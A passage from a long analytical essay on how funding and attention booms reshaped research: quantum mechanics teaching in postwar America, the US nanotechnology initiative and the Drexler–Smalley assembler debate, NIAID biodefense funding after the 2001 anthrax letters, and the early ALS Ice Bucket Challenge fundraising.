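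To find out whether class size mattered, Kaiser collected lecture notes from graduate courses of the 1950s. In courses that still discussed interpretation, classes averaged 12.7 students and interpretive material made up 12.8% of the notes. In the more practical courses, classes averaged 39.3 students and the share was 2.6%. The larger classes did less total study of interpretation, even though they had more students. If 12.7 students each spend 12.8% of a course on interpretation, that adds up to 1.6 courses' worth of study, while 39.3 students at 2.6% make only 1.0. So the change in the classroom looks like displacement and not just dilution.

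However, the lecture notes Kaiser cites come from only eight instructors, and he had to estimate some class sizes from the number of doctorates the department awarded four or five years later. An instructor who disliked philosophy might also have skipped it regardless of class size.

Textbooks provide a larger sample. Kaiser and his assistants classified all 6,261 homework problems in the 33 graduate textbooks on quantum mechanics that American physicists published between 1949 and 1979. Only about 10% of the problems required an answer in words. The proportion was much higher in some books published after enrollments fell, and it was more than half in one from 1976. But not every problem that requires an answer in words is about interpretation. One of Kaiser's examples from the new books is whether a blackbody always appears black.

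At Stanford, exams changed along with class size. In the early 1950s, 10 to 12 graduate students entered each year, and the faculty kept detailed notes on how each one did in oral exams. By 1969 there were 37 entrants, the faculty had stopped taking these notes, and written exams consisted mostly of calculations. The faculty considered true-false questions to save time on grading. In 1972 only 16 students entered, and that September 40% of the exam problems asked for short answers or essays, almost twice the proportion in the previous decade.

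The number of students could also affect which topics physicists studied. In the early 1950s Berkeley let go a young theorist who worked on difficult questions in quantum field theory. The department chair had no complaint about his research or teaching, but said his topic could not easily provide thesis projects. The department had more than two hundred graduate students to supervise and wanted someone "more useful to us". This is only one case, and nobody has counted how many physicists worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics before and after enrollments rose.

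### Other explanations

Physicists had stopped discussing interpretation even though its questions were unanswered, as they still are. Nor had they all lost interest during the war, when they had to produce practical results quickly. *Physics Between War and Peace* argues that the war affected every aspect of postwar physics, and those effects may well have made many teachers more practical. But Lothar Nordheim, who had directed physics research at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory and went on to work on the hydrogen bomb, spent much of his 1950 course at Duke, which had a dozen students, on conceptual puzzles.

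Kaiser found no correlation between the style of a department's quantum course and where its students went to work, so employers' needs don't explain the change either, even though industry was hiring more new physics PhDs than universities were by 1953 and electronics companies had little use for philosophy. Forman blamed military money for turning physicists toward practical tasks. Kaiser agrees that the money mattered but thinks Forman's explanation leaves out how it changed teaching, which he argues happened largely through the number of students.

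International evidence supports him. British and Soviet textbooks also had few discussion questions while enrollments were high. France, West Germany and Austria had no such enrollment surge, and their textbooks kept long chapters on interpretation. Those three countries also had stronger philosophical traditions in physics. But tradition alone can't account for the difference, because American textbooks of the 1930s had discussed interpretation too.

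Sputnik did not start the change. The Caltech complaint, the Berkeley dismissal and most of the lecture notes date from before October 1957, and Britain's textbooks changed without a post-Sputnik burst. The satellite probably kept American classes large for another decade.

Politics also complicates Kaiser's comparison of two quantum mechanics textbooks. Leonard Schiff's practical text of 1949 introduced the theory's central equation on page 21, while David Bohm's of 1951 reached it on page 191, after several chapters on concepts. Both got excellent reviews, but Schiff's became the standard text and had two more editions, while Bohm's had no further editions in his lifetime. Schiff's book may have done better because its homework problems suited large classes, but Bohm had also lost his job at Princeton and left the country after refusing to give names to a congressional committee hunting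 for Communists.

### Quantum foundations after the crash

With fewer students and prospects, some physicists returned to questions neglected during the boom. Stanford started an informal seminar on "speculations in physics" in 1972, and Richard Feynman taught a small class at Caltech where students could bring any puzzle they liked. According to Physics Today's summary, Kaiser argues in *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011) that the collapse of the job market led physicists back to theoretical work driven by curiosity, which eventually contributed to quantum information science, the use of quantum effects to process and send information.

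The crash does not fully explain the interest in these questions. In 1964, when American enrollments were still rising, John Bell, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, published the theorem that made some of them testable. John Clauser, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, helped carry out the first experimental test in 1972, and Bell's result would have been worth testing even in a good job market. The change of direction was also not universal, and Physics Today's *Santa Barbara physics and the long 1970s* notes that many physicists got through the decade with few changes to their work.

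The revival seems to have been incomplete in teaching. The physicist Robert Griffiths (2007), in *Approaches for improving students' understanding of quantum mechanics*, was still urging colleagues to connect students' mistakes with the theory's unresolved foundations. If Kaiser's explanation is right, discussion questions should have become rarer again as classes filled up during the second boom, in the 1980s. His survey of textbooks stops in 1979, so it can't test this.

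## Nanotechnology after the US national programme of 2000

Scientists and officials promoted nanotechnology inside the US government for several years before President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in January 2000. No single event made it a public subject in the way that Sputnik did for American physics. Reported federal spending on nanotechnology quadrupled within a decade of the announcement. The word had become popular as a name for machines that would build products molecule by molecule, but the government applied it to almost any research on very small structures.

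### From tiny factories to a range of sizes

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining, and the American engineer Eric Drexler popularized it in the 1980s, especially with his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler proposed the *molecular assembler*, a device that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together so precisely that each reaction added a known piece to the product. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) lists what he expected of assemblers, including perfectly precise goods made without pollution, something close to immortality, and the colonization of the solar system. Drexler also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth.

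Part of nanotechnology's promise came from a scaling argument. A mechanical arm a millionth as long as another, moving at the same speed, completes its stroke in a millionth of the time. Drexler reasoned that a factory of such arms could therefore produce a million times as much for its weight.

The NNI grew out of meetings that staff from several federal agencies began holding in November 1996 to discuss their research on very small structures (Congressional Research Service, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, 2015). They became an official working group in 1998 and had drafted a plan for a national initiative by August 1999.

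The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) repeats the official definition of nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at about 1 to 100 nanometers, where unusual phenomena make new applications possible. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometers thick. Grouping research by size makes sense because a material's color, strength or melting point can change at this scale, and because people from different disciplines need the same expensive instruments to study it. But researchers can meet the definition without building a machine or even starting a new line of work.

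Much existing chemistry, materials science and electronics therefore qualified immediately. The 1999 report written to prepare the initiative described photography and catalysis as "old" nanotechnologies. But the philosopher Joachim Schummer, in *On the novelty of nanotechnology*, counted 73 uses of "new" and 21 of "revolution" in the report's 28 introductory pages.

Drexler responded by dropping the word "nanotechnology" and calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing", to avoid confusion with all the other work that now went by the old name. People now also disagree about how broad the term "alignment" should be.

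### A budget made by adding up

The National Nanotechnology Initiative has no central fund. Each agency decides how much of its research spending counts as nanotechnology, and officials add up the amounts. The total can rise because Congress provides more money, because more proposals about small structures win ordinary grants, or because an agency changes what it counts.

| Fiscal year | $ million | Fiscal year | $ million |
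|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 464 | 2012 | 1,857 |
| 2002 | 697 | 2013 | 1,550 |
| 2003 | 760 | 2014 | 1,574 |
| 2004 | 989 | 2015 (estimate) | 1,488 |
| 2005 | 1,200 | 2016 | 1,560 |
| 2006 | 1,351 | 2017–2022 (yearly average) | about 1,900 |
| 2007 | 1,424 | 2023 | 2,162 |
| 2008 | 1,555 | 2024 | 2,248 |
| 2009 | 1,702 | 2025 (estimate) | 2,122 |
| 2010 | 1,913 | 2026 (request) | 1,449 |
| 2011 | 1,847 | | |

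The figures up to 2015 come from the Congressional Research Service's compilation of official budgets, which lists another $511 million of economic stimulus money for 2009. The 2016 figure comes from JD Supra's *NNI Publishes Supplement to President's 2018 Budget Request*, and those from 2023 on come from the government's budget supplements. The average for 2017–2022 is based on what remains of the official cumulative total of nearly $47 billion after subtracting the other years and about $5 billion of pandemic spending.

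In cash terms, the total passed its 2010 peak by 2023. But consumer prices rose by more than 40% between 2010 and 2024, so the 2024 budget was worth nearly a fifth less than 2010's. The 2026 figure is only the Trump administration's request. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that Congress largely preserved core research funding that year.

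Some of the changes in reported spending come from how agencies count it. The NIH's reported nanotechnology spending rose from $215 million in 2007 to $305 million in 2008, when the agency adopted a new system for sorting its projects. The National Nanotechnology Initiative warned on its budget page that the difference did not necessarily reflect a change in the research. In 2024, NASA reported $80 million, up from $14 million the year before, after including work from its science division that it had previously left out. NASA's increase accounted for $66 million of the $87 million growth in the national total that year.

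A federal agency that pays for emergency medical products reported almost $5 billion of COVID-19-related nanotechnology investments in 2020–2022. The yearly totals exclude this money, but the cumulative total must include it, because otherwise regular spending would have averaged about $2.8 billion a year in 2017–2022, well above any year on record.

Most of the money now comes from agencies' core programs, where proposals about nanoparticles compete with proposals on other subjects. The NIH's nanotechnology total more than doubled after 2015, even as its dedicated nanotechnology programs ended. The growth probably reflects real demand for nanoparticles in medicine, but it also makes the total less useful as a measure of what the government has chosen to promote. The National Nanotechnology Initiative acknowledged in its 2025 supplement that deciding what counts as nanotechnology "can be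 challenging". The National Science Foundation has about 6,000 active awards with full or partial nanoscale content, according to its *National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

### Old work under a new prefix

According to a 2016 account in Slate, one of the writer's colleagues called nanotechnology "a 14-letter fast-track to funding". Chemists, physicists and materials scientists became nanotechnologists almost overnight, at least in public. This would be expected if relabeling, or describing unchanged work in new words, is much easier than changing topic. But an anecdote can't show how common relabeling was.

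Counting papers that contain "nano" can't show whether researchers changed their subject, because the count also rises when they change only their wording. In *Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology*, Arora, Youtie and colleagues (2014) measured how common the prefix was in a collection of nanotechnology papers covering 21 years, including papers that did not use it. Fewer than 10% of the papers from the early 1990s used a term beginning with "nano", compared with nearly 80% by 2010. So most of the early research that now counts as nanotechnology was described in other terms at the time.

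The increase of about 70 percentage points overstates the share of papers that were relabeled, because some of the new terms described new things. Carbon nanotubes, for example, became a major subject only after 1991 and had no older name to replace. Newcomers also learned the current vocabulary along with the subject, so a young chemist who wrote "nanoparticle" in 2010 may never have used another term. Arora and colleagues could not fully separate wording encouraged by policy from changes in the research itself.

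The field did show some signs of real change. In 2000, its vocabulary centered on a few general words such as "nanostructure". By 2010, researchers were also using a wider range of more specialized terms, more than they would have needed just to make a grant application appealing. The share of papers oriented toward biomedicine had also risen, from just over 5% to more than 11%.

Chemists examined the same problem in *Impact of Nanotechnology on Chemistry*, a project of the international body that standardizes chemical terms. They searched the literature for words beginning with "nano", sorted the results by year, country and source, and repeated the search in the most cited journals of each branch of chemistry. The share of nanotechnology papers in chemistry journals rose from 12% in 1996–97 to 26% in 2006–07. The word was therefore well established before Clinton's announcement, and some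 of its later spread would probably have happened without the NNI. Like Arora and colleagues' study, the project measured the use of vocabulary, so it did not establish how many papers were old work under a new name.

In *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, a scientist considered what would happen if the word "nano" suddenly caused grant applications to fail. The scientist first thought that nothing would change, because researchers would relabel their work again, but later qualified this view.

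### The argument over assemblers

Richard Smalley, the best-known critic of Drexler's idea, was also a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology program. He was a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. He credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology, but in 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. To control a reaction, an assembler would need several "fingers" to hold the atoms involved. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

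Drexler answered in an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange on December 1, 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers and that an assembler would position whole molecules, whose bonded atoms need no separate support. He added that enzymes and ribosomes, the structures that make proteins in living cells, also work without fingers.

Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes. He agreed that they do precise chemistry, but objected that the known ones need water and can't make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. He argued that an assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry nobody had discovered.

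Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers would control conveyors and positioning devices, which would bring molecules together in the right place and keep them from reacting with anything else. Chemists could already produce metals, diamond and nanotubes without living cells, and he argued that mechanical control would let them build more complex things. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose another product. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually gives a reaction other than the intended one, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

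Drexler and Smalley disagreed mainly about how many useful reactions a machine could control by position alone. Drexler relied on the calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), and Smalley on his judgment as a chemist. Neither cited an experiment that settled the question.

Two days after the exchange appeared, President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The House had passed it by 405 votes to 19, and the Senate by unanimous consent. It authorized about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies. According to the text in the U.S. Code, it also ordered a one-time study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves as they move about in a liquid, much as soap molecules form a film. Drexler saw self-assembly as a useful first step, but his proposed machines would put each molecule in place.

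The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* shows that its review committee took its instructions from the act. The committee's 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, nevertheless considered Drexler's proposals. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the systems he proposed would achieve, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make, but it did not find them impossible. It recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to experimental demonstrations.

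This conclusion supports the government's decision to leave molecular manufacturing out of its main plans. Drexler himself said that it needed a large, coordinated engineering effort, not a collection of separate science projects, and that was a lot to ask for based on calculations. Nobody has built a nanofactory since, but this is weaker evidence against his idea than it seems, because nobody has made the effort he proposed.

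Others believe that Drexler's idea was pushed out because it threatened support for everyone else's research. In April 2000, three months after Clinton's announcement, the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read essay in *Wired* about the dangers of new technologies. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanobots, followed in 2002. Baum reports that Smalley thought speculation about such dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Smalley ended the exchange by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". He had just read 30 essays by students, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

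The New Atlantis (2004) wrote that politicians thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing, not in the stain-resistant trousers and other modest products that the industry's advocates had in mind. If so, Drexler's vision helped attract money that went to other people. Smalley's doubts about the number of usable reactions were a serious objection to that vision, though not a proof that assemblers were impossible, so the magazine went too far in claiming that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler.

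Both explanations may be right, since Smalley could sincerely have believed that the chemistry wouldn't work and also wanted the frightening talk to stop. The technical objections were a good reason not to build a national program around assemblers, but a poor reason for a program already spending almost $1 billion a year to avoid inexpensive experiments on the disputed reactions. These accounts don't show displacement, which would mean that the NNI took people or money away from research on assemblers. Drexler's clearest loss was the name "nanotechnology", and with it a claim to the new funding.

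### What remained

The program has continued since the act's spending authorizations ended in 2008. That year the House voted 407 to 6 for a bill to amend the act, but the Senate never voted on it, and later attempts up to 2015 also failed. The agencies kept funding nanotechnology through their regular budgets, and many of the act's other provisions had no end date. PCAST (2023), the president's council of science advisers, recommended ending or substantially revising the act because nanotechnology was now "fully established". Officials considered updating it instead, and in April 2026 the government was still publishing the annual report that the act requires.

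Shared laboratories and instruments have become a larger part of the program's purpose. In 2024, agencies reported $251 million for research infrastructure, including the Energy Department's nanoscale research centers and a network of university facilities supported by the National Science Foundation. The administration's 2026 request would have cut total NNI funding by 32% from the year before, but infrastructure funding by only 15%. Infrastructure funding would have risen slightly at the Energy Department and fallen from $25 million to $4 million at the National Science Foundation. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* proposed keeping the initials and renaming the program the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure.

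The nanotechnology label has also outlasted several changes in what governments want from it. The 2025 supplement, published under President Biden, had chapters on Nano4EARTH, a climate program. The National Science and Technology Council's 2026 supplement, published under President Trump, had none and presented nanotechnology as a foundation for artificial intelligence, energy dominance and space dominance. Its examples of small-business nanotechnology projects included infrared windows for hypersonic vehicles and peptides for controlling invasive ants.

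## Biodefense research after the anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and news organizations. The spores infected 22 people and killed five, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a ten-year review from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). NIAID, the part of the NIH that studies infections and the immune system, received much of the new federal money for research on biodefense, which means protecting people against the deliberate release of dangerous organisms. Its biodefense budget grew from $42 million in 2001 to $1,658 million in 2005. Biodefense remained one of the institute's three main programs until 2026, when its leaders set out to drop it as a separate priority.

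### The new money

The US fiscal year ends on September 30, so the 2001 figures describe the institute almost exactly as it was before the anthrax letters.

| Fiscal year | Biodefense budget ($ million) | Other budget ($ million) | Biodefense grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 491 | 3,478 |
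| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 887 (estimate) | 3,280 (estimate) |

The figures come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), a question-and-answer document in which the institute defended itself against critics. In 2003, a separate NIH account provided another $371 million for biodefense buildings, bringing that year's total to the $1.5 billion that officials usually quoted.

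University laboratories, which depend mainly on research project grants, received little of the initial increase in funding. NIAID's total budget rose by $1.37 billion between 2002 and 2003. According to NIAID's published breakdown, 32% of the increase went to research contracts, 27% to construction and 18% to project grants. Spending on project grants rose by $249 million, but their share of the budget fell from 64.5% to 47.4%. The new facilities included two national and nine regional laboratories for work on dangerous organisms.

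Few researchers were already working in the field when the money arrived. Birmingham (2003), in *The growing pains of biodefense*, interviewed Ariella Rosengard, one of only two researchers in the United States known to have worked on true smallpox proteins before September 11. NIAID had rejected her application. Other scientists wondered how many successful applicants had much experience with the organisms they would study. Alfred Sommer, the dean of a leading school of public health, expected many newcomers to contribute little and drop out, and a few good ones to make biodefense their career.

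### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005, the journal *Science* published a protest to the NIH's director from 758 microbiologists who had reviewed or received the agency's grants. In *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, Altman, Bassler and colleagues wrote that the priority given to biodefense had brought "a massive efflux of funding, institutions, and investigators" from other research on microbes. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that another 77 scientists from the NIH's own laboratories soon joined the protest.

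The signers searched the NIH's public grant database for grants reviewed by four of its review panels. They compared fiscal years 1996–2000 with the period from fiscal year 2001 to January 2005.

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change, according to the signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | +1,500% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% |
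| Other model microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% |

Going from 33 grants to 497 is an increase of about 1,400%, but the error hardly matters. The 41% fall in grants for work on model microbes was the more serious charge. Biologists use these species, such as *E. coli*, to learn how cells work in general, and the findings often apply to many diseases. Carol Gross, a signer who studied *E. coli*, told UCSF, her university, that she had kept her own grants but many excellent scientists had not. She also said young people were finding it very hard to enter the field.

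### Checking the two sets of numbers

NIAID replied that the biodefense money was additional. It said the administration had already decided to spend the money, and that the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security would have received it if the NIH had not. The institute also had technical objections to the signers' count.

One was that the second period was eight months shorter than the first, which is true but explains only part of the fall. Adjusted for length, the four panels' grants for model microbes fell from 98 a year (490 over five years) to about 67 a year (289 over four and a third years), a drop of 32% instead of 41%. Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell by 16% instead of 27%. Agencies often award few grants in the first months of a fiscal year, so this adjustment may be too small. But even if the panels' proposals had won no grants between October 2004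 and January 2005, the drops would still be 26% and 9%.

The objection about panels is stronger. NIAID counted 21 panels that reviewed its grants on bacterial physiology in 2000, and 30 in 2004. If each panel had handled an equal share, the four panels in the letter would have gone from 19% of the grants to 13%, and the number of grants they reviewed would have fallen by 30% without any change in the total. The real shares were probably unequal, but the example shows that new panels alone could have produced a fall about as large as the one the signers found.

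NIAID's figures don't settle the matter either. The institute showed that grants on bacterial physiology had risen when all panels were counted, but that total included biodefense grants, so the remaining grants could still have fallen. The "other grants" in its table exclude biodefense but include AIDS, allergy and immunology, so they could have held steady while basic bacteriology shrank. NIAID also objected that the public database was unsuitable for comparing fields, yet NIH (2005) used search terms from the same database for its own review of bacteriology grants two months later. Settling the dispute would require a count of bacteriology grants outside biodefense from all the panels, which neither side published.

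### Dilution and displacement

Across the institute as a whole, biodefense grew from 95 of 3,337 project grants in 2001, or 3%, to an estimated 887 of 4,167 in 2005, or 21%. Other grants became a smaller share of the total, though their number rose by 38, about 1%. Spending on them rose by 23%, nearly all because the average cost per grant increased from about $408,000 to $495,000.

NIAID's budget outside biodefense grew by 32% between 2001 and 2005, while the budget of the NIH as a whole grew by 31%. This rough comparison suggests that biodefense did not take money from NIAID's other programs on a large scale.

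Between 2003 and 2005, the number of biodefense grants rose by 396 while the number of other grants fell by 198. NIAID attributed the fall to rising costs at a time of slower budget growth, which is plausible because the money for other research kept increasing. Some of the change may also have come from accounting, because the institute had paid for many studies of anthrax and plague from its general microbiology budget before 2003 and then moved them to the biodefense budget. Such a transfer, like relabeling by researchers, makes biodefense look larger and other research smaller without changing what anyone does.

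The signers may have noticed the shift before it was clear in the totals. A project grant usually lasts four or five years, so most of the grants in any year's total were awarded in earlier years. In 2004, biodefense accounted for 18% of all NIAID project grants but 27% of the newly awarded ones. The share of new grants mattered more to a microbiologist whose own grant was about to run out.

Anthrax vaccine is the one clear exception to NIAID's claim that biodefense funding was purely additional. The administration's 2003 budget proposal included $250 million for the NIH to buy the vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending*. Congress removed the money because it didn't want the NIH to buy medicines, but the administration still told NIAID to obtain the vaccine. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, told Birmingham that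 this left him with an "unfunded mandate". He arranged to cover the cost, by then $233 million, from existing budgets over two years.

Half of the 2003 portion of the $233 million came from biodefense itself and half from AIDS and other research, and Fauci planned to take the whole 2004 portion from biodefense. Infection Control Today's *Infectious Diseases and HIV Physicians Oppose Shifting NIAID Research Dollars* (2003) put the 2003 portion at $145 million, which would mean a loss of about $73 million for research outside biodefense. If NIAID divided the $233 million equally between the two years, the loss was about $58 million. Either way, the loss was 2–3% of what the institute spent outside biodefense in 2003.

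NIAID found the money by cutting six months from grants, so a five-year project lasted four and a half years. This displaced a small amount of research money, and Fauci called it a one-time measure. AIDS researchers doubted that it would happen only once. Douglas Richman, who directed an AIDS research center in San Diego, said similar cuts had forced him to close it temporarily the year before.

It is also uncertain how much of the $1.5 billion the NIH would have received anyway, for other research. The agency's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003 only if biodefense is included. Without that money, the NIH would have been about $2 billion short of doubling, and Congress might have made up some of the difference with money for other research. But civilian biodefense spending across the government rose from $414 million in 2001 to more than $7 billion in 2005. Political support for this spending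 was so strong that, if the NIH had not received the $1.5 billion, most of it would probably have gone to biodefense through another agency.

The claim that researchers left other fields is the hardest to check, because neither side followed individual scientists. NIAID didn't deny that some had moved. It replied that biodefense gave experienced researchers new uses for their knowledge and gave young ones a place to start. Its success rates for 2004 provide some indirect evidence. Applicants won 316 biodefense grants, a success rate of 25.9%, and 845 other grants, a success rate of 23.5%, which implies about 1,200 and 3,600 applications. So within three years of the anthrax letters, about a quarter of the applications were for biodefense.

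This seems surprisingly fast if biomedical scientists are as reluctant to change topic as Myers found, but many of the applicants may not have changed topic much. NIAID's biodefense list included *Salmonella* and drug-resistant tuberculosis, so a specialist in either could apply without changing organism.

The two sides used different standards, so even a complete count would not have shown whether biodefense distorted the institute's priorities. The signers judged research by its importance to public health, and anthrax makes very few people ill in an ordinary year. The government wanted protection against an attack that was unlikely but could kill a great many people. Some experts on biological weapons thought the government had greatly overestimated the chance of such an attack, and the five deaths in 2001 were too little evidence to settle the question.

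### From anthrax to pandemics

Biodefense research at NIAID soon covered much more than likely weapons. Its first agenda, in 2002, covered the most dangerous agents, such as those that cause smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague. A later agenda added organisms that are harder to spread or less likely to cause widespread harm. By 2005, the biodefense list had more than 50 organisms, including influenza and the coronavirus that causes SARS.

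This makes the label "biodefense" a poor guide to what researchers were studying. The signers had named tuberculosis, salmonellosis and shigellosis as diseases of high public-health importance, and NIAID pointed out that biodefense money supported research on all three. Between 2000 and 2004 its funding for outside research on *Salmonella* rose by 270%, and on *Shigella* by 560%. Some of the growth therefore went to ordinary diseases, although such percentages can be large because the starting amounts were small.

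The broad definition probably also helped the program survive, since new outbreaks kept giving it a purpose after the anthrax letters had left the news. According to NIAID's *Congressional Justification FY 2027*, the institute spent $1,946 million on outside research into biodefense and emerging infectious diseases in 2025. That was 37% of its spending on outside research. But the program's $1,658 million in 2005 was worth about $2.7 billion in 2025 dollars, so its funding had fallen by more than a quarter after inflation. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figure leaves out the institute's own laboratories.

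Biodefense also became permanent outside the NIH. Project BioShield paid companies to develop and supply drugs and vaccines for emergencies. By about 2014 it had added 11 products to the national stockpile, and the government had invested around $79 billion in civilian biodefense since 2001, according to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*.

COVID-19 was the program's largest test. Before the pandemic, scientists at NIAID and several universities had worked out how to hold the spike protein of a related coronavirus, MERS, in the shape that antibodies recognize best. Several COVID-19 vaccines used the same method. In Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*, Nahid Bhadelia, who directs a center on emerging infections at Boston University, credits NIAID's earlier basic research with helping to make the vaccines possible in record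 time.

It is harder to say how much the shock of 2001 contributed. The institute would probably have funded some coronavirus research after the SARS outbreak of 2003 even without a biodefense program, though perhaps less of it. The vaccines are good evidence that studying a family of viruses in advance can be useful, but weaker evidence for the original focus on anthrax and smallpox.

### Dropping the priority

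The leaders of NIAID and the NIH drew a different lesson from the pandemic. In January 2026, Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya proposed in *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases* to replace the institute's three aims (HIV, biodefense and pandemic preparedness, and everything else) with two, infectious diseases and immunology. They argued that NIAID's work had neither prevented the pandemic nor spared Americans some of the highest excess mortality in the developed world. They wrote that because nobody can accurately predict the next outbreak, the best preparation is to improve the treatment of common infections.

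Their first argument sets a standard that a research institute could hardly meet. NIAID can help produce a vaccine, but it can't close a border or persuade people to be vaccinated, and deaths depended on policy and behavior. A fairer test would be how many people would have died if the vaccines had arrived later. Their point about prediction is more reasonable, although Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Scientific American that scientists know which groups of viruses are more likely to cause pandemics. They can prepare for those groups without predicting the exact virus.

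In February, a *Nature* investigation, republished in Scientific American, found that NIAID staff had been told to remove the terms "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's website. Employees told *Nature* that the NIH's principal deputy director had also ordered a review of grants in these areas, which accounted for about a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget. The website order gives researchers a reason to drop these labels from their work, the reverse of the relabeling in 2003. An influenza specialist who once stressed the pandemic threat can now stress seasonal flu, so a keyword search would exaggerate the decline in research.

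The administration's budget request for 2027 shows no sign of a shift away from biodefense in particular. It would cut outside research on biodefense and emerging infections to $1,325 million, 32% less than in 2025. It would also cut HIV research and all other research by almost exactly the same proportion, so biodefense would keep its 37% share. Officials may simply have applied the old proportions to categories they were about to abolish. Congress may also reject the cuts. For 2026, the administration requested $4.2 billion for the whole institute, and Congress provided $6.6 billion.

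Grant counts for 2026 would also be hard to interpret. The NIH as a whole had 7,400 fewer grants in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before, according to CIDRAP's *NIH sees 7,400 fewer grants during fiscal year 2026*, so biodefense grants could have fallen sharply even if the institute's priorities had not changed.

The new direction seems likely to continue for now. In November 2026 the NIH appointed John Powers, who wrote the January proposal with two others, as NIAID's director. He will carry out the institute's recently released strategic plan, according to NIH's *Dr. John H. Powers III to serve as director* (2026). The law still authorizes the NIH to run a research program on virus families that could cause a pandemic, so a later director could revive the priority without new legislation.

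Some of NIAID's money may go to biodefense through the military. The *Interagency Agreement* between the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) and the NIH, released in September 2026, allows the NIH to transfer funds to the department, which would use them to develop treatments, tests and protective equipment against biological and other threats. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, called for the agreement's immediate termination. *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds to Cover Department of Defense* (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, 2026) records her warning that it could divert billions of dollars from research on diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis.

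Donovan (2026) argues in *Inside the DoW's Raid on NIH Funds* that the agreement puts effectively no limit on the transfers. However, the NIH must place each order itself, and either side can withdraw with 180 days' notice. The amount was still unclear when Gould (2026) reported on the dispute in *House Democrat Says the Pentagon Sought NIH Funds for Defense Use*. If the transfers are large and come from grants for other diseases, they would be a much clearer case of displacement than anything the microbiologists showed in 2005.

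## ALS research after the Ice Bucket Challenge of 2014

In the summer of 2014, about 17 million people posted videos of themselves pouring buckets of ice water over their heads, and many gave money to charities for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). ALS, also called Lou Gehrig's disease, destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and most patients die within two to five years of diagnosis. The disease had not suddenly become more common, so of the five booms, the Ice Bucket Challenge makes it easiest to separate the effects of attention from the effects of need.

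The challenge became linked to ALS partly by chance. According to Sohn's *The Ice Bucket Challenge delivers* (2017), it seems to have started as a general way of raising money, for causes ranging from cancer to a mayoral campaign. In mid-July, Chris Kennedy, a professional golfer in Florida, took the challenge for ALS because a relative had the disease. The challenge then reached Pete Frates, a former baseball player with ALS and a large online following, whose supporters made it famous.

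Attention also fell quickly. Donations had dropped to near their old level by September 2014. In Ipsos' *ALS Survey* (2018), just over half of Americans did not know that the challenge had been for ALS.

A simple before-and-after comparison will overstate the campaign's effect, because some of the growth in ALS research was coming anyway. No sudden discovery set off the boom, but researchers told Alzforum (*Divvying Up the Ice-Bucket Dollars*, 2015) that the timing was perfect, because newly identified genes and promising experimental treatments were already attracting drug companies. *Global research trends in biomarkers, therapeutic targets, and drugs* counts 114 papers on these aspects of ALS in 2013 and 182 in 2014, and most of the work behind the 2014 papers must predate the challenge.

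### Projects that were waiting for money

About half of the $220 million raised worldwide went to one American charity, the ALS Association. About 2.5 million people gave it $115 million between July 29 and September 15, according to Fox News' *Here's what has happened since the Ice Bucket Challenge was born*. The association had raised $2.8 million in the same period a year earlier. Its annual budget was normally about $25 million, and roughly a quarter of that went to research. It set aside $77 million of the new money for research, $23 million for patient services, $10 million for education, and $5 million for fundraising and processing fees.

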